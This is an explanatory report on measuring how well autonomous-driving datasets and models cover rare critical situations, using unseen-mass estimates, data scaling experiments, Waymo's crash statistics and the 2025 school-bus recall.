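Suppose a dataset has 100,000 independent situations of 125 types, and 50 of the types occur exactly once. The estimated unseen mass is 50/100,000, or 0.0005, so the car should meet a type missing from the dataset about once every 2,000 situations. This estimate covers all missing types together, unlike the coupon collector method, which limits how common any one missing type can be.

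Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, worked out how accurate it is. If *f*₁ types occur once and *f*₂ occur twice among *n* situations, the typical error is approximately

√( [2*f*₂/*n* + (*f*₁/*n*)(1 − *f*₁/*n*)] / *n* )

With 15 types seen twice, the typical error in the example is about 0.00009. The car would then probably meet a new type once every 1,500 to 3,100 situations, a range narrow enough to plan with.

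Suppose all 100,000 situations are critical, the tolerated failure rate is one in 100,000, and the unseen mass is 0.0005. A model that always fails on new types would then fail at least 50 times as often as the limit allows. To meet the limit, the model would have to handle at least 98% of the situations of new types correctly, even if it never failed on the others. A team in that position should keep collecting data or show that its model copes with unfamiliar types.

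Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can always estimate the unseen mass to within a given percentage, however large the dataset. Their proof compares two worlds that can produce identical samples, although the unseen mass in one is 1.4 times that in the other. The Good–Turing estimate achieves this accuracy when the tail is heavy, but it can fail when probabilities drop quickly, for example when each type is half as common as the one before.

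This limitation is less serious for driving than it sounds. If traffic has a heavy tail, as Koopman argues, the many rare types of situation make surprises hard to eliminate but also make the total probability of those types easier to estimate. If the tail is light, the percentage error may be large, but Rajaraman and colleagues' limit on the absolute error still applies. For 100,000 situations, the typical absolute error is at most about 0.0025, however the situations are distributed.

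### Predicting what a larger fleet will meet

A company that plans to expand also wants to know how many new types a longer period of driving will bring. The problem goes back to Alexander Corbet, a naturalist who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell how he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher what another two years would yield. A formula that Good and Toulmin later published adds and subtracts the counts in turn:

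118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75 new species

The formula works if the second period is no longer than the first. For longer periods its errors grow quickly, because it multiplies the counts by ever larger numbers. Orlitsky and colleagues found a way to reduce these errors, and proved that predictions from a sample of n situations can extend to about ln(n) times as many. For 100,000 situations that is about 11.5 times, so without further assumptions a team can't predict what a fleet will find in a thousand times as many.

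To look further ahead, statisticians assume that the probabilities of rare types follow a power law, a common form of heavy tail. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, recommends a simple formula for this case. If a dataset contains *S* types, a share *a* of them seen once, then driving *r* times as much again should reveal about

*S* × [(1 + *r*)ᵃ − 1]

new types. With 125 types, of which 50 (40%) occur once, a fleet that meets a thousand times as many situations would find about 1,860 new ones. That is fifteen times as many types as the developers knew about when they released the car. The prediction depends entirely on whether the power law continues among types nobody has seen, which the existing data can't confirm.

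Engineers can also look at when each new scenario was discovered. JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), a project report from a German reliability consultancy, proposes recording these times during a measurement campaign and fitting the Crow-AMSAA model to the falling rate of discovery. In this model, which comes from reliability testing, the total number of discoveries grows as a power of time. If a campaign finds 200 scenarios in its first 1,000 hours and 300 in its first 10,000, the fitted rate at the end is about one new scenario every 190 hours.

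Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, which ignores the order of the data, this approach would clearly show a jump in discoveries when the cars enter a new city. JHP considers its goal fully achieved, but its project report doesn't compare any prediction with what cars later found.

### Long drives through the same weather

All these calculations assume that the situations are independent, but those in recorded traffic aren't. If a camera films one near miss for a thousand frames and engineers count each frame separately, they record that type of situation a thousand times instead of once. The type is then left out of the count of types seen once, so the dataset looks more complete than it is.

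*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows how large the error can be. In its example, all types are equally common, there are far more types than observations, and each observation usually repeats the previous one. If the type changes at most once in a hundred steps on average, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass averages 1% or less, although the true value is at least 75%. More data of the same kind will not necessarily fix this.

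Their remedy is to leave out a whole stretch of the recording instead of a single observation. For each situation, the method excludes everything recorded shortly before and after it, then checks whether the same type of situation occurs anywhere else. The stretch must be long enough for conditions to have changed completely. For frames of one near miss, a few minutes would probably be enough. For snow, it might have to be a whole winter, so two winters of data would provide very few independent examples.

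Eriksson solves this by treating days, rather than single butterflies, as independent. For driving, the unit would be a drive or a day on the road. The Good–Toulmin formula remains accurate if each day can contain only a limited number of types. But nobody yet knows how to calculate a proper margin of error for it when one day can reveal several types, as almost any day on the road does.

### Blind-spot mass

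A type with one recording no longer counts as unseen, but a model may not learn much from one recording. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) therefore add up the probabilities of all types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. With a threshold of one, this total is the unseen mass. With a threshold of five, they report a total of 94.9% for two unrelated datasets, and conclude that deployed models in general have too little data for most of what they encounter.

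One dataset contains 1,674 short recordings from wrist sensors, which a model uses to recognise activities such as walking and falling. The other contains 275 hospital admissions, sorted by main diagnosis. Of these admissions, 261 (94.9%) had a diagnosis that occurred fewer than five times in the data. There are thousands of possible diagnoses, so such a small sample was bound to give a high figure.

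The 94.9% figure for the wrist sensors depends on how finely Pal and colleagues divided the recordings. They list counts for five activities, which range from 122 to 307, all well above a threshold of five. To get 94.9%, they also divided the activities by small differences in the sensor's angle and the intensity of movement, but they don't state how many divisions they used. With coarser or finer divisions, the two datasets would no longer have matched, so the match is weak evidence of a general law.

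A third dataset, with 1,533 five-second recordings of two people doing 14 activities, shows the effect directly. Pal and colleagues found 44 types when they also distinguished six ranges of sensor tilt, and 78 when they added three levels of intensity. The average number of recordings per type fell from 110 to 20, and the blind-spot mass rose, although neither the data nor the model had changed. If they had kept dividing until every recording was its own type, the blind-spot mass would have reached 100%.

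Pal and colleagues calculated these results with *plug-in probabilities* rather than the Good–Turing formula, although they present their measure as an application of Good–Turing estimation. They took each type's share of the dataset as its true probability, so a type absent from the data has a probability of zero. The 94.9% is the share of recordings whose type occurs one to four times, and missing types add nothing to it.

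They also don't explain why the threshold should be five examples. Elsewhere in the paper they use 20 and 150, and at 150 a model with 144 recordings of people walking downstairs counts as blind to that activity. Five examples are far too few for testing, since five successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below 45%, at 95% confidence. They may be plenty for training if the type resembles others that the model already handles well. The recordings of the two people also overlap by half, so five of them may cover just 15 seconds of one person's movement.

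What matters is whether the model is worse at the scarce types. Pal and colleagues split its accuracy into two parts, where *B* is the blind-spot mass:

overall accuracy = (1 − *B*) × accuracy on well-represented types + *B* × accuracy on scarce types

A blind-spot mass of 95% does no harm if the model is equally accurate inside and outside the blind spot. The paper reports accuracy for each activity but not for these two groups, so its results don't show that scarcity made the model unreliable. The measure is more useful for deciding what data to collect next, because it shows which types of situation add most to the blind-spot mass.

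The Good–Turing estimate depends on the division into types in the same way. If engineers also divide the 100,000 situations by clothing colour and road surface, 5,000 types might occur only once instead of 50, and the estimated unseen mass would rise from 0.05% to 5%. Both estimates are valid for the division they use. A sensible division would group situations that the model handles about equally well, so that a new type is a new risk. But a manufacturer can lower the estimate by choosing broader types.

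### Small samples

Unseen mass also matters for language models, which can give different answers to the same question. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" fifteen times. It named six countries, three of them only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer will be a new country is therefore 3/15, or 20%.

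With so few answers, one more or one fewer country seen once would change the estimate by about seven percentage points. Vipulanandan and colleagues therefore move the estimate towards 50%, and move it further when types seen once make up more of the observed probability. In the example, this changes the estimate from 20% to 20.4%, closer to the true value of 21%, which they made up for the illustration. By Rajaraman and colleagues' formula, the typical error with these counts is about 17 percentage points, so an estimate within one point of the truth would be luck.

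They also ran 360 experiments on artificial data, in samples of 25 to 1,000, and on words from Shakespeare and Google's collection of texts. Their estimates of unseen mass were about as good as Good–Turing's on the artificial data and often better on the words. The correction would make little difference for a large driving dataset. With their settings, it would raise an estimate of 0.0005 to about 0.00054. It also doesn't help with dependent data, because the samples in the experiments were random.

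### How to test the estimates

Zhao and colleagues list when to stop testing and how much risk then remains among the open questions of scenario-based testing. Estimates of unseen mass could help answer both, but someone must first check them against later driving. Neither Hauer and colleagues nor Roßberg and colleagues did so. Roßberg and colleagues set aside 4,217 scenes, but used them to judge how well the network grouped and predicted traffic.

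A company with a large fleet could run the test with data it already has. Its engineers would finish defining the types before looking at the results, and would let labellers mark a situation as "none of these". They would estimate the unseen mass from the first six months of driving, then classify 100,000 independent situations from the following months. If the estimate was 0.0005, about 50 of these later situations should belong to types absent from the first six months. A count below about 28 or above 72 would be evidence against the method.

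Splitting one set of recordings at random is too easy a test, because both halves contain the same streets, seasons and vehicles. The engineers should also compare summer with winter and one city with another. Suppose the estimate predicts 50 new situations, and the engineers find 52 in the same city but 400 in the next. The company can then use the estimate to decide when to stop collecting in the first city, but not whether to expand to another. Even a method that passes both comparisons can't predict situations involving things that don't exist yet, such as a new kind of electric scooter.

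The engineers should repeat the calculation with coarser and finer types, and record how often the model fails in the new situations. If it fails no more often in these than in other situations, the types are finer than they need to be, and the company can stop collecting data earlier than the estimate suggests. If it fails much more often, the company can multiply the unseen mass by that failure rate to get the share of situations in which missing types cause a failure, and compare this share with the failure rate it tolerates.

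## Do more critical cases in training make a model safer?

More training examples of a critical situation usually make a model better at handling it, but each new example helps less than the one before, and the gain depends on what else the dataset contains. A minimum such as the five examples Pal and colleagues used for blind-spot mass would make sense only if researchers knew how a model's failure rate in a situation falls as training examples of that situation are added. Several experiments, mostly in driving, have measured parts of this relationship.

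### Adding cases of one rare type

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) came closest to directly measuring whether more critical cases make a model safer. The team, which included engineers from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, trained a model to imitate human drivers by planning the car's path for the next six seconds. They sorted 2 million recorded examples into 23 situation types and picked two that the model handled badly. They then added cases of those two while keeping the total amount of data constant, and measured how far the planned path was from the human driver's.

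| Situation type | Original data | Some cases added | More cases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change towards a side road | 4,972 cases, error 0.788 | 7,218 cases, error 0.711 | 21,836 cases, error 0.529 |
| Joining a highway from a side road | 643 cases, error 0.786 | 1,485 cases, error 0.653 | 2,569 cases, error 0.593 |

With about four times as many cases, the error fell by 33% for the lane change and 25% for joining the highway. The 25% reduction took fewer than 2,000 extra cases. (The paper prints it as 22.8%, which doesn't match its own figures.) On the curve that Zheng and colleagues fitted to their whole dataset, reducing the average error by 23% would take four times as much data of every kind, or 6 million extra examples.

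This is good evidence that a few thousand well-chosen cases can improve a model where it performs poorly. But a path closer to the human driver's is not necessarily safer, and the table has one result for each amount of data, with no margin of error.

Models that match pictures with text also show diminishing returns. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) compared how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, occurred in five large training datasets with the performance of 34 models. Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency went with about the same gain in performance. If a model recognised 50% of wheelchairs after 1,000 training images and 60% after 10,000, it would need about 100,000 to reach 70%.

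The pattern remained when the 50 million training images most similar to the test images were removed. However, the study compared concepts that were already common or rare instead of changing how often any one concept appeared, so common objects may also be easier to recognise for other reasons.

### Fitting and extending a learning curve

To extend a learning curve beyond their measurements, engineers fit a formula to it. The simplest is a power law,

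error = *β* × *n*⁻ᶜ

where *n* is the number of training cases and *β* and *c* are constants. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line with a slope of −*c*.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians at night after training on 1,000 of them, and 5% after training on 16,000. Sixteen times as many cases halved the error, so *c* is ln(2)/ln(16), or 0.25. Cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/*c*) times as many cases, which is 10,000 times as many here, so getting from 10% to 1% would take 10 million night-time pedestrians.

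The number of cases needed depends heavily on *c*. If *c* were 0.5, a tenfold gain would take 100 times as many cases. With the 0.188 that Zheng and colleagues measured for their whole dataset, it would take about 210,000 times as many. Their figures for the two rare types, lane changes and highway entries, fit values of about 0.27 and 0.20, so a tenfold gain on each would take roughly 26 million lane changes and 53 million highway entries. These last two estimates are too uncertain to plan with, because each rests on only three measurements.

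Learning curves also tend to flatten, so engineers often add a floor *ε*, an error that remains however much data they collect:

error = *ε* + *β* × *n*⁻ᶜ

The detector's two results fit a curve with a floor of 3% just as well as they fit the straight line. On that curve, 10 million pedestrians would reduce the miss rate only to 3.1%, and no number would reduce it to 1%. The team could try to find out which is right by training on 4,000 pedestrians, for which the two predicted miss rates are 7.1% and 6.7%. But if the team has only 1,000 pedestrians for testing, chance alone typically shifts the measured rate by 0.8 percentage points.

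Rare events make this problem worse. A team with few cases has to extend the curve a long way, using measurements from a small test set. It has no curve for a type of event it has never recorded. A curve for the whole dataset is a poor substitute because it mostly reflects common situations.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA checked such forecasts in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). They trained a driving model on ten datasets, doubling in size from 16 to 8,192 hours. After choosing among four formulas, they fitted curves to the results up to 2,048 hours and used them to forecast how much data the model would need to match its accuracy on the two largest datasets.

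Seven of the eight forecasts were too low. The curve for all driving gave a forecast of 4,793 hours for a result that actually took 8,192. The forecast for turns, which made up 5% of the data, was 2,789 hours, about a third of the true figure. The forecast for lane changes, which were rarer still, was much closer at 10,000 hours, so rarity isn't the only cause of forecast errors.

Using all ten results, Naumann and colleagues estimated that reducing the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. Their fitted curve levels off only about 7% below the error already reached, so on this curve no amount of data would reduce the error by 10%. The amount of data that a situation requires also depends on the model, since a larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours instead of 8,192.

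### From better imitation to safer driving

The errors above come from *open-loop* tests, which compare the model's plan with what a human driver did in a recording. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives a simulated car, and its decisions affect the situations it faces next. More data has helped less reliably in closed-loop tests.

Naumann and colleagues ran their models in two simulated motorway scenarios with little traffic. The average distance the car drove before leaving the road levelled off at about 1 km once the models had trained on 256 hours of data, although the open-loop error kept falling. In closed-loop tests by Zheng and colleagues, the safety score rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 examples.

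One explanation is that human drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small mistake soon puts the model in a situation that its training data doesn't cover. Ten times as many recordings of good driving may do little to fix this.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo study based on 447,000 hours of driving, found that failures in closed-loop simulation kept falling as training used more computing power. But the researchers increased model size and the amount of data together, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of extra cases. They also counted a drive as a failure if the car travelled much more or much less distance than the human driver, even without a collision. They caution that they would need to test a far wider range of computing power to establish a power law for these failures.

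### Training on the hardest driving

Other researchers have changed the share of difficult cases. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues used over 14,000 hours of driving by Waymo's fleet, cut into more than 5 million ten-second segments. A separate model scored each segment by how likely it was to end in a collision or near miss when other driving software handled it in simulation.

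A driving model collided in 1.46% of ordinary test segments when trained on all the data and in 1.50% when trained on a random tenth of it, which is practically the same. Training on a tenth of the data but gradually favouring difficult segments lowered the rate to 1.25%. With only the easiest tenth, the rate was 4.15%.

Training only on the most difficult tenth gave a collision rate of 1.23%, but the model became worse at following its route and staying on the road in easy segments. A company that trains this way still has to record all of its data to find the difficult tenth.

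*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) also trained models on the hardest 1%. It compared pure imitation with a method that adds a penalty for collisions and leaving the road. The table gives the share of test segments in which the car collided or left the road.

| Training data | Imitation, hardest 1% of tests | Imitation, all tests | With penalty, hardest 1% of tests | With penalty, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
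| All driving (6.4 million segments) | 9.7% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Hardest 10% (400,000) | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Hardest 1% (40,000) | 7.7% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 3.4% |

These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed number of critical cases. The hardest 10% includes the hardest 1%, so both datasets contain the same 40,000 extreme segments. Yet the imitation model that also trained on 360,000 milder ones did better on the extreme tests. The full dataset comes from a different period, but if its mix was similar, it had about 64,000 extreme segments, more than either of the others, and its model did worst. (The researchers trained each model only three times, so the gap between 5.8% and 7.7% could partly be chance.)

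Adding the penalty reduced failures in the hardest tests more than any change to the training data did. It also made the cars drive more hesitantly, especially after training on hard cases. With the penalty, a model trained on all driving covered 95% of the distance the human driver did, compared with 88% after training on the hardest 10% and 75% after training on the hardest 1%.

Real crashes are even scarcer than hard segments. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 144 crashes involving 385 road users from about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents. They used these crashes and a much larger collection of everyday driving to train a model that rates how closely a simulated road user's behaviour resembles real unsafe behaviour. Across seven test settings, driving models trained against opponents chosen using these ratings succeeded 9.2% more often on average than those trained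 against opponents chosen by older, hand-written rules.

So a small number of crashes can be useful if they guide a simulator. But 144 is the number of crashes left after selection, and the improvement is evidence that realistic opponents help. Neither shows how many crashes a dataset needs.

### Targeted data or more data

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, argue that collecting more ordinary data is far too slow. They work for Mobileye, which develops driving systems, and the article presents the company's alternative. They assume that a model's *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, falls as data and model size grow, following a power law with an exponent of 0.1. Reducing the loss from one in a hundred to one in a million would then take 10⁴⁰ times as much data and a model 10⁴⁰ times as large.

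The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the same curve continues over the whole distance. The article's explanation for the slow progress is more convincing. A failure that occurs only when a fallen motorcyclist is lying in the road hardly affects the average loss, so training does little to correct it. Mobileye's Meteor software looks for a failure that occurs in many variations of one situation, such as pedestrians whose legs are hidden, then finds or generates more examples for training. The company claims that this is more efficient than adding more data, but the article contains no measurements of how much safer the resulting models are.

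Waymo puts more emphasis on scale. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) claims that the company's driving models benefit from the same scaling laws as language models. Waymo also uses simulation to practise rare events, so the two companies disagree less than their slogans suggest. The article doesn't give figures for the effect of scale or simulation.

The published experiments support choosing training cases that target a model's weakness, at least when the team knows what that weakness is. Most of these experiments come from companies, but they include numbers that others can examine. Bronstein and colleagues found that ten times as much unselected data brought no significant benefit, while favouring hard cases reduced collisions by about 15%.

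Targeting can do harm if the added data is too narrow. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, used 1,000 images of rare things, such as geese or a ship, to measure what general image-and-text models forgot after further training on driving data. The driving models they tested had forgotten a substantial amount, and one overlooked kerbs and rocks that its original version had recognised. Models trained on a single driving dataset forgot more than models trained on an equal amount of data from several. A team that adds thousands of night-time pedestrians from one city should therefore also check that its model still recognises other hazards, such as a fallen branch.

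### Help from other situations

Setting a separate minimum for each situation type assumes that a model learns each type only from examples of that type. Zheng and colleagues tested this by removing two types from training (steering around an obstacle on a highway, and waiting to turn). With 50,000 training examples of the other 21 types, the model's error was larger on the missing types than on similar types it had trained on. With 2 million examples, the gap was much smaller, and the model did better on the highway obstacles than on the similar types. It had apparently combined what it learned from fast driving and from steering around obstacles at low speed.

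Image models can also handle new combinations of familiar objects. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma et al., 2025) tested models on pictures of objects that never appeared together in their training data. When searching for a picture from a description, the models did about as well on these as on familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the number of times each object appeared in training predicted their success.

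If a dataset has 1 million images of streets and 100 of wheelchairs, the geometric mean of the two counts is √(1,000,000 × 100), or 10,000. Collecting ten times as many wheelchair images would raise the mean as much as collecting ten times as many street images, but would take 900 new images instead of 9 million. On this evidence, a team should first collect more of the rarest ingredient, and it may not need to fill every combination in a coverage table.

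That works less well when the meaning depends on how the ingredients relate to each other. In Koopman's example, a pedestrian leaning on a stop sign and a road worker holding one both involve a person and a stop sign, but they require different driving. Wiedemer and colleagues studied only which objects were present, and they warn that more complex combinations may be less predictable.

Models can also learn from other road users. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* trained some models only on the movements of the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around Waymo's cars, then tested how well they predicted the movements of the Waymo car itself. Ten miles of observing others helped as much as two to three miles of recorded driving by the car. Waymo's own vehicles collected all the data, so observations from other sources may help less.

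Training in one place may transfer only partly to another. *Dash2Sim* (2026) reconstructed roadworks from dashcam videos in 17 cities. Training on one city made a cautious driving model move ahead much more readily, but the model also left the drivable area more often. Adding the other cities reduced those failures by 16.2%. Some of that reduction may come from the amount of data rather than its variety, since each new city also added recordings.

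### A dose-response experiment

None of these experiments supports a minimum number of training cases. Papers that propose requirements for datasets don't give one either. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) calls a dataset complete if it has "enough instances of each variation", but gives no general figure for "enough".

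A decisive experiment would resemble a drug trial that compares several doses. The researchers would choose a few critical situation types in advance and train otherwise identical models on different numbers of cases. They would have to separate the number of cases from their share of the dataset, which most of the studies above changed together. Three training sets would be enough for a first comparison:

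| Training set | Night-time pedestrians | All cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% |
| B | 10,000 | 1 million | 1% |
| C | 10,000 | 10 million | 0.1% |

If B and C do equally well and both beat A, the number of cases is probably what matters. If C does no better than A, the share matters more. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving situations, includes an experiment that limits roadworks to 20% of the training data and leaves the test data unchanged. But the limit also makes the training set smaller. Replacing the removed recordings with ordinary ones would avoid this.

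The researchers should repeat the comparison with and without related types, such as cyclists at night, to measure how much the related types help. They should also train each model several times and test it in closed-loop simulation, on both ordinary driving and the chosen types. They would need about 35,000 independent test cases for each model to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.8%. Training would also be expensive. Zheng and colleagues used 512 high-end processors to train a single model on 2 million examples.

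Before training on the largest dataset, the researchers should publish a forecast based on the smaller ones, with a margin of error. If the forecast is right for several types, developers would have some reason to plan with such curves. The experiment would also have to include a larger network, because in the NVIDIA study a larger network cut the data requirement by 63%. A number that changes that much between two models can't serve as a general minimum.

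## Does evidence gathered before release hold up in use?

A good test result justifies trust in a model only if the model performs about as well in use. This is hard to check for rare critical situations, because few systems have been in use long enough to encounter many of them. Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough for a partial check. Language models answer so many requests that failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests still occur in use.

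### Waymo's record after 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its public data page, Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human crash rates come from police records for the same areas, excluding motorways, and are weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

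| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | about 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |

Most of these counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges allow only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes and treat the human figures as exact. The reduction is large even at the unfavourable end of each range.

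The human figures are not exact, however. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The comparison group also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody has good figures for how far they drive.

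IIHS, the insurers' research body, did its own analysis in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using crash reports that companies must send to the federal government. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver. IIHS reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that those 64 crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, amount to 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. Allowing only for chance, a count of 64 gives a range of roughly 59% to 75% for that reduction.

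IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, but the cities differed widely. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash, but they would leave readers who saw only one of them with very different impressions of the car.

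Koopman has long argued that such records are too short to judge death rates. Waymo's total is just below the 275 million miles that RAND calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so one or two deaths would be weak evidence about Waymo's safety. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, which gives it more cases to compare but doesn't show how its death rate alone compares with that of human drivers.

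Koopman also objects that the software keeps changing. Many versions drove the 271 million miles, so the average would hardly change if the latest version were worse. Waymo's cars have had about one serious crash per 90 million miles. If a new release doubled that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, would have a serious crash about every 23 weeks instead of every 45. It would take years to notice the difference from those crashes alone.

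Atlanta best illustrates his doubts about new cities. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles there, and its page reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so a car only as safe as a human driver would still have had about a one in seven chance of having none. Analysts also see a limit in the data because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

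Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets, and these objections don't undermine that finding. They are about whether it also applies to the next version, the next city and the rarest harms. A fault that appeared in 2025 shows why the next version is a worry.

### Driving past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA considered other similar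 incidents very likely because the driving system had passed 100 million miles in July.

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes stopped waiting for school buses and drove on. The cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After the change, the system sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on. Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous by itself.

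The situation was common. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters every single week", according to CBS News. Waymo's list of situations also included it, since the cars normally stopped for school buses and could ask a remote assistant whether a bus had its signals on. In a coverage score with a single cell for "stopped school bus", that cell would therefore have counted as covered both before and after the August release.

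Less is public about the tests before that release. In written testimony to the Senate, Waymo described 12 methods for deciding whether its system is ready, including simulation, test tracks and road driving, each with internal acceptance criteria. The recall report doesn't state how many school-bus stops the engineers used to test the August software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025) asked Waymo for all its tests related to the problem and for how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

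### Whether the fix worked

Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November 2025, after validation it described as successful, and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last from 14 November, and no collisions.

The Austin school district (Austin ISD) had a longer list. All its buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. The district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) counts 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after 5 November, by which time Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place to solve the problem. Waymo didn't finish installing the updates until 17 November, so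 some of the cars involved in those five violations may still have had the old software.

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park, where Waymo tested two cars for four hours. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director then saw "another two or three violations", and by mid-January the total was 24. A four-hour test was unlikely to find the remaining faults. If the cars still failed at one stop in 1,000, they would have had about a 90% chance of completing 100 test stops without a mistake.

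One of the January failures had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). More pictures of school buses might have let the car decide without asking. But the assistant made the critical error, and a dataset that tests only the model would not have contained it.

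On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a new one, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the software. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The lack of citations may mean that later changes worked better than the first, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police don't cite every violation.

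By the end of the month Waymo had recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars for two other faults. Some cars had entered closed motorway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### What the school buses show about counting

Nobody outside Waymo can say whether its cars were worse than human drivers around school buses. Austin's cameras record about 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, and on 12 January five human drivers passed the same bus that a Waymo car did. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each met. The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school travel times, and Waymo declined. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* reports that Waymo responded to one of the later violations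 by pointing to its low rate of pedestrian injuries. That rate is strong evidence that the cars are safe overall, but weak evidence that they are safe around school buses.

Rough arithmetic suggests that testing the software on enough stopped buses could have helped. Suppose the fleet encountered 3,000 stopped buses a week in the autumn of 2025 and passed three of them illegally, a failure rate of one in 1,000. By the rule of three, a test of 3,000 independent stops would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault. The fleet would have recorded that many stops in a week, and running the August software on such recordings before any car used it on the road might well have revealed the problem.

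A larger test would have helped only if it measured the right outcome. All the cars avoided a collision, so a test that scored collisions would have passed every stop, whether it contained 3,000 stops or 3 million. The testers would also have had to repeat the test on each new version.

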